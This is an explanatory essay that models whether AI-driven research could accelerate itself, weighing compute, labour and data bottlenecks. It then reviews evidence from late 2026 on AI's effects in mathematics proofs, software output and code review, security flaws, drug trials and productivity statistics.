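Cunningham and colleagues treat compute as one of several possible limits on how fast AI research could speed itself up. People could still be needed for some of the work, for instance because AI systems lack "taste", the ability to choose which ideas are worth testing. A shortage of chips could hold back experiments, the AI systems doing the research, or the final training of a new model. Companies could also run short of good data.

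Data may matter more than algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using each year's public methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and newer model designs by a factor of 3.7. Their experiments were far smaller than a leading company's training runs and covered only the first stage of training. Part of the gain from data came from people working out better ways to extract and filter text, and AI could do more of that work.

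Even a strong feedback loop may speed up progress only briefly. Suppose a model's cost comes equally from two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would halve the total cost, and further progress would depend entirely on the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which need large experiments to test.

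They reduce the whole loop to one condition. It multiplies the return to research, the response of research effort to better AI, and the response of AI capabilities to better algorithms:

return to research × response of effort × response of capabilities > 1

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithms and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They put the last term at 6.5, based on how scores rise with computing power. With these values, the loop sustains itself if one extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

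Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in productivity is about 9 percent for each point the models improve. Anthropic's models gained 16 points after the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, and its staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the gain, which would make the feedback loop even weaker.

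But an average over more than a year can hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If most of the productivity gain came with the last few points, the current figure could be above 15 percent even with the average below it. The calculation is reasonable evidence that the loop wasn't sustaining itself over the whole period, but it is a poor basis for predicting what the loop will do next.

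### More researchers or abler ones

In the simple version of r, ability and quantity are interchangeable, so enough copies of a weak researcher could replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. His model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

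Suppose a company has 100 human researchers, and AI can do half of the research tasks. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, even unlimited AI labour would give the company only about as much research as 590 people, because the 100 humans still have to do the other half. If instead AI can do nearly every task, but the company's chips can run only the equivalent of 900 AI researchers, then teaching the AI more tasks can't take the company past the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. For research to keep speeding up, AI has to learn more tasks and the company has to be able to run more AI researchers, and the slower of these limits the pace.

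Efficiency appears to be the slower one. Tadepalli estimates that it was growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 in natural logarithms, while research staff was growing by 0.86 in the same units. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, just above the threshold of one.

For capability, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on the longest tasks that AI completes half the time. He measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. He estimates that each doubling of this length lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. After he removes the improvement that came from additional compute, the capability ratio is 3.45, well above one.

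Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both ratios exceeded one in 49 percent of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of a takeoff. The result depends most on the rate at which efficiency is improving, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Better data on that rate alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

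The model leaves out experiments. Its compute only runs AI researchers, who never wait for a test result, so the 49 percent figure does not account for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure. The model also leaves out AI with better judgement than any human about what to study, except as an ordinary gain in efficiency. A takeoff could be less likely or more likely than his draws imply, depending on which omission matters more.

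### Seven times faster since February

Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal figures for its own models. The paper, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), argued that companies should use pretraining loss to set shared safety limits.

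*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The data don't show what caused the change. It could be a strengthening loop, since OpenAI's use of AI in research grew rapidly over the same months. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, proposes an explanation that doesn't require AI researchers. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. The bend in the curve coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two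 years of research coming to fruition.

The earlier data fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Progress after such a long stall looks fast by comparison. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and that a change in how they split text into pieces may have affected the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts that it is.

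A sevenfold change in loss isn't a sevenfold change in ability either. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no matching break in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

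### What a doubling would imply

METR had more direct access to Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI's own research probably accounted for most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

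The blogger nostalgebraist gives a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that. The speed of Anthropic's progress doubled once, about a year later, so Anthropic may have got the same gain from the same method.

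If METR is right about the cause, the speed-up is evidence about the compute bottleneck. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) points out that research labour grew faster but compute didn't. If experiments were a strict limit, the extra labour would have achieved very little. Davidson concludes that the strongest bottleneck views are wrong, but that compute could still become the limit later.

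In the two-input formula with equal weights, doubling research effort through labour alone takes four times the labour at an elasticity of 1 and about 7.5 times at 0.6. At 0.5, no amount of labour is quite enough. But if AI labour raised effort only 1.5-fold and something else supplied the rest of the speed-up, three times the labour would be enough even at 0.5. The evidence from Anthropic therefore counts against an elasticity near zero but is compatible with one low enough to stop a takeoff.

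Progress could become faster without continuing to accelerate. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if the feedback loop of AI improving AI did not sustain itself. He thinks the evidence doesn't settle whether it would.

AI companies could measure the elasticity much better than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers alone, twice the compute alone, or twice both.

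## What abundant AI has and has not changed by late 2026

Comparing fields is a rougher but broader test than asking research managers about compute, which would reveal one bottleneck in one industry. The comparison is possible because by late 2026 people in every field could buy large amounts of capable AI. If the value of extra cognition depends on complementary inputs, fields that need little besides thought should have changed first and most. Mathematics should lead, followed by software, where people still have to review code, release it and find a use for it. Medicine should come last because of its long trials.

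### A proof of 17 million lines

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. The agents may have had human help, since the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

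On November 20, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about a function that determines how prime numbers are distributed.

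Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within a day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had confirmed the proof was valid.

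Explaining the proof will take much longer. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to write it out ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". At 50 pages a day, reading it would take almost 14 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

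How much this matters depends on what mathematics is supposed to produce. Many mathematicians had already proved theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems now hold unconditionally. But anyone who hoped a proof would supply methods for other problems has to wait until somebody understands the proof.

AI is making the proof easier to read, too. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Rubinstein also used three AI systems to write a guide for human readers. His computers finished checking the whole Lean proof on November 21, but the guide's 265-page draft of November 22 still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

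AI can also find mistakes faster than people do. According to Torres, Alessandro Masullo wrote a 940-page proof of a more general form of the hypothesis without using AI. One mathematician had been reading it for months, but readers using AI models reported problems within about eight hours of it going online.

But a readable account may not match the argument the computer checked. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to its written one. The theorem stands, but readers of the written version may be learning a different argument. Mathematicians have also begun using Lean to claim theorems before explaining them properly, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted in September.

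Human guidance may still matter for the hardest problems. In a Quanta Magazine article that Torres summarises, Konstantin Kakaes contrasts the months Alpöge spent steering Claude with 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt each.

Conferences are already rationing readers' time. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, used to get about 800 submissions. The conference's list, *STOC 2027 Submissions* (2026), had 1,665 in November. The organisers write in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They now limit each author to five submissions, publish all submissions with the authors' names, and require a video of an author explaining the work. There might have been even more submissions without these rules.

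To make the video, authors have to understand some of the work themselves, though AI can help write the script. Hiring committees face the same problem. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal from theory faculty that committees consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and test how well the candidate understands them. Soviet émigrés faced a similar shortage of attention in the 1990s.

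### From code to customers

Software takes more steps to reach its users than a theorem does. A developer saves a set of code changes as a commit, then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to accept changes into the shared version. A release packages that version for users.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table adds up the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

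| Stage | Output with AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers might adopt a tool just when they are about to work harder, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at two tools without AI. Developers who bought a GitHub subscription had no lasting rise in commits, while those who adopted Docker, which packages software, made 23 percent more. Enthusiasm alone therefore probably explains only a small part of the AI effect.

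These figures slightly exaggerate the gap between commits and releases. The 180 percent rise in commits includes work by autonomous agents, but the 30 percent rise in releases leaves out any effect of those agents, because they can't publish releases themselves. Without the agents' work, commits rose by about 145 percent. A count of releases also misses any improvement in their contents.

Demirer and colleagues used the autocomplete results to estimate how easily more output from one stage can replace human effort at the next. They got an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which makes people a severe bottleneck. They estimate that if human effort stayed the same, unlimited code would raise the number of files changed by at most 59 percent and the number of releases by only about 9 percent.

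Agents that work alongside developers exceeded both ceilings, raising the number of files changed by 187 percent and releases by 20 percent. They therefore seem to have taken over some of the later steps too. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards the end of the process as tools improve. Their elasticity estimate is only suggestive, because they fitted two unknowns to five results from a single tool.

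Developers are releasing more new software, but its total use hasn't risen. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat. The number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled, while their total downloads kept falling.

The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent during 2025. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra apps aren't giving people better matches to their tastes. But if the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, a third more apps would still reach ten ratings. Some people may have found an app that suits them better, even though people don't spend more time on apps overall.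 Good apps may also go unnoticed, because app stores can recommend only a limited number.

### Fewer people checking

A company that runs short of reviewers can stop requiring people to review everything. In June 2025, the chief technology officer at a mid-sized software company set engineers a goal of using AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026, the average developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The typical request also got larger, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces.

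The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers rose by only 50 percent. People reviewed 68 percent of requests, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. AI reviewed 84 percent, up from 19 percent.

Despite this, the share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise. This suggests that the company avoided a sudden drop in quality, but the measure includes only mistakes that somebody notices and reverses, not code that works today but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues also can't say exactly how much of the doubling AI caused, because output rose for everyone at once in early 2026, and something other than AI may have been the reason. They estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.1.

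Some companies go further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction from StrongDM to its AI agents that forbids any human review of code. Where people do review AI's code, it can take more of their time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but changes labelled as AI's work took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to acceptance.

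The two main software studies are compatible. Demirer and colleagues also found that pull requests more than doubled, but much of the gain disappeared between pull requests and releases. The study by He and colleagues has no data on that later stage or on whether customers got more from the software. It does show that removing people from one step at the company raised that step's output.

### Flaws to fix and patients to find

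In computer security, AI has made flaws easier to find, but people still have to confirm and repair them. The security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). So about 4 percent were marked as fixed. Some of the others may be recent, and maintainers may have fixed some without anybody updating the list.

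Repairs can speed up when one company owns the code and pays people to fix it. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, and credits language models for the large number (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Many widely used programs have no such owner, and their volunteer maintainers can't hire staff to handle a sudden increase in reports.

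Medicine has plenty of candidate molecules but still lacks patients for trials and the time to run them. Santoro wrote in ProMarket that the first sizeable group of AI-designed drugs reached final-stage trials only in 2026. Drugs usually spend years in earlier trials, so most of these molecules must have been designed with much weaker AI than today's. If a molecule designed in 2026 entered early trials in 2027 and spent three years there and four in final-stage trials, regulators couldn't consider it before 2034. The slow pace fits the prediction about complementary inputs, but it isn't evidence of how well today's AI designs drugs.

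### Looking for AI in the national accounts

Noah Smith observed in Noahpinion that American productivity growth has been decent but unremarkable, even as AI solved famous mathematical problems. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing to GDP. The software results also help to explain why growth has not been faster. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Is Software Eating the World?* that software-producing industries make up only about 6 percent of the American economy outside farming. Even if every developer adopted AI, and 30 percent more releases raised the value of these industries' output by 30 percent, total output would rise by only about 1.8 percent. Over three years, this would add about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, which ordinary year-to-year variation could hide.

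National statistics don't have a separate category for AI. Bontadini and colleagues suggest tracking it through the price of using AI and the share of income that goes to the owners of AI-related capital, such as software and computing equipment. As with computers, if the share falls while the price falls, that would point to weak links.

The price of AI has fallen quickly. A million tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies charge for, cost $45 from a leading model in March 2023 and $21 in March 2026. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the price, adjusted for the models' capabilities, fell by about 38 percent a year. But the adjustment is crude. They divide the price by a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model scoring 150 counts as 20 percent more capable than one scoring 125. The index measures the distance between models but has no natural zero, so such percentages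 aren't meaningful.

The income share of software and related research has risen sharply in the United States since 2017, but mostly within the software industry. Elsewhere, the share going to digital capital has risen modestly. Part of this difference comes from how cloud services are recorded. If a bank buys a server, statisticians count it as the bank's capital, but if the bank rents the same computing power, they count the payment as a running cost and credit the income to the cloud company. When Bontadini and colleagues add the rented computing back, other industries look more digitally advanced, although the figures can't separate AI from ordinary cloud computing.

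Bontadini and colleagues tested for weak links in nine industries across twelve countries. They found elasticities of substitution below one for all the inputs they compared, the same pattern that Jones and Tonetti found in computing. In a simulation where the price of computing and software falls by 10 percent a year, these inputs' share of costs reaches zero within 30 years, and labour's share rises.

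This is good evidence that earlier software had to work alongside people and other equipment, but weak evidence about AI, because the data end in 2019. Bontadini and colleagues accept that AI might do work that used to require human judgement or change how firms combine their tasks. Either could raise the elasticity above one and lower labour's share instead.

### Bottlenecks, delay, measurement or ability

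| Field | What AI made cheap | What is still scarce | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Searching for proofs | People who understand them | Famous problems solved, twice the submissions to STOC |
| Software | Writing code | Review, release and users | 2.8 times the commits, 1.3 times the releases, no rise in total app use |
| Security | Finding flaws | People to fix them | 217 marked fixed, 4,866 more reported |
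| Medicine | Candidate molecules | Patients and time | First sizeable group in final-stage trials |
| Whole economy | Computing and AI services | Possibly new ways of organising firms | Unremarkable productivity growth |

As expected, the fields with fewer bottlenecks generally changed sooner. But mathematics and software are also the fields where a computer can most easily check an answer, which makes it easier to train AI to do them well. AI might have advanced most there because it is better at those tasks, not because they need fewer other inputs.

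Fields such as history and legal theory could help separate the two explanations. They need little equipment, but no computer can check whether an interpretation is right. If AI transforms them as quickly as it has transformed mathematics, complementary inputs probably matter most. If scholars find that AI's interpretations still aren't good enough, a gap in AI's abilities is the more likely explanation.

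People may also need time to learn to use AI and to reorganise their work. One study compares the spread of AI to that of computers, which raised productivity only after firms had changed their procedures and trained their staff. In the company it examined, developers completed about 12 percent more pull requests when they first adopted AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. When a better model came out, developers who used AI gained no more than other developers.

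Demirer and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, crediting better models more than practice. Among people who adopted the coding agent Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect on commits jumped when a more capable model arrived. The benefit of autocomplete, whose underlying model didn't change during the period they studied, didn't grow.

Neither result settles whether the main limit was the model's ability or the delay while developers gained experience. The study by He and colleagues had very few developers without AI left to compare, and a better model could have helped everyone at once, for example through AI reviewers. The earliest users of Claude Code were probably unusually skilled and keen. A company could find out by giving a new model to randomly chosen developers while equally experienced colleagues kept the old one, then counting releases as well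 as commits. If the new model immediately raised releases, ability was the main limit. If releases rose only as developers gained experience, whichever model they had, much of the gap was due to delay.

Poor measurement can explain some of the missing productivity growth, especially where firms rent AI. It can't easily explain flat app downloads, which the stores count directly, or thousands of reported flaws with no recorded repair. If measurement were the main problem, correcting past statistics for cloud services and better models should reveal growth that had already happened. If the corrections barely changed the figures, most of the missing growth would need another explanation.

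Spending on AI could eventually provide the most direct test of bottlenecks. Suppose the price of AI falls tenfold relative to another input. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, firms would use about three times as much AI relative to that input, so their relative spending on AI would fall by about two-thirds. If the elasticity is 2, they would use a hundred times as much, and their relative spending would rise tenfold.

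At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Spending on any new tool rises while people are still adopting it, so this increase does not show that the elasticity is well above one, though it looks that way. The test will become useful once most firms have adopted AI, if its price keeps falling. If their spending on AI then shrinks as a share of costs, AI is running into bottlenecks. If the share keeps growing, firms are finding ways to replace the inputs that were expected to limit it.
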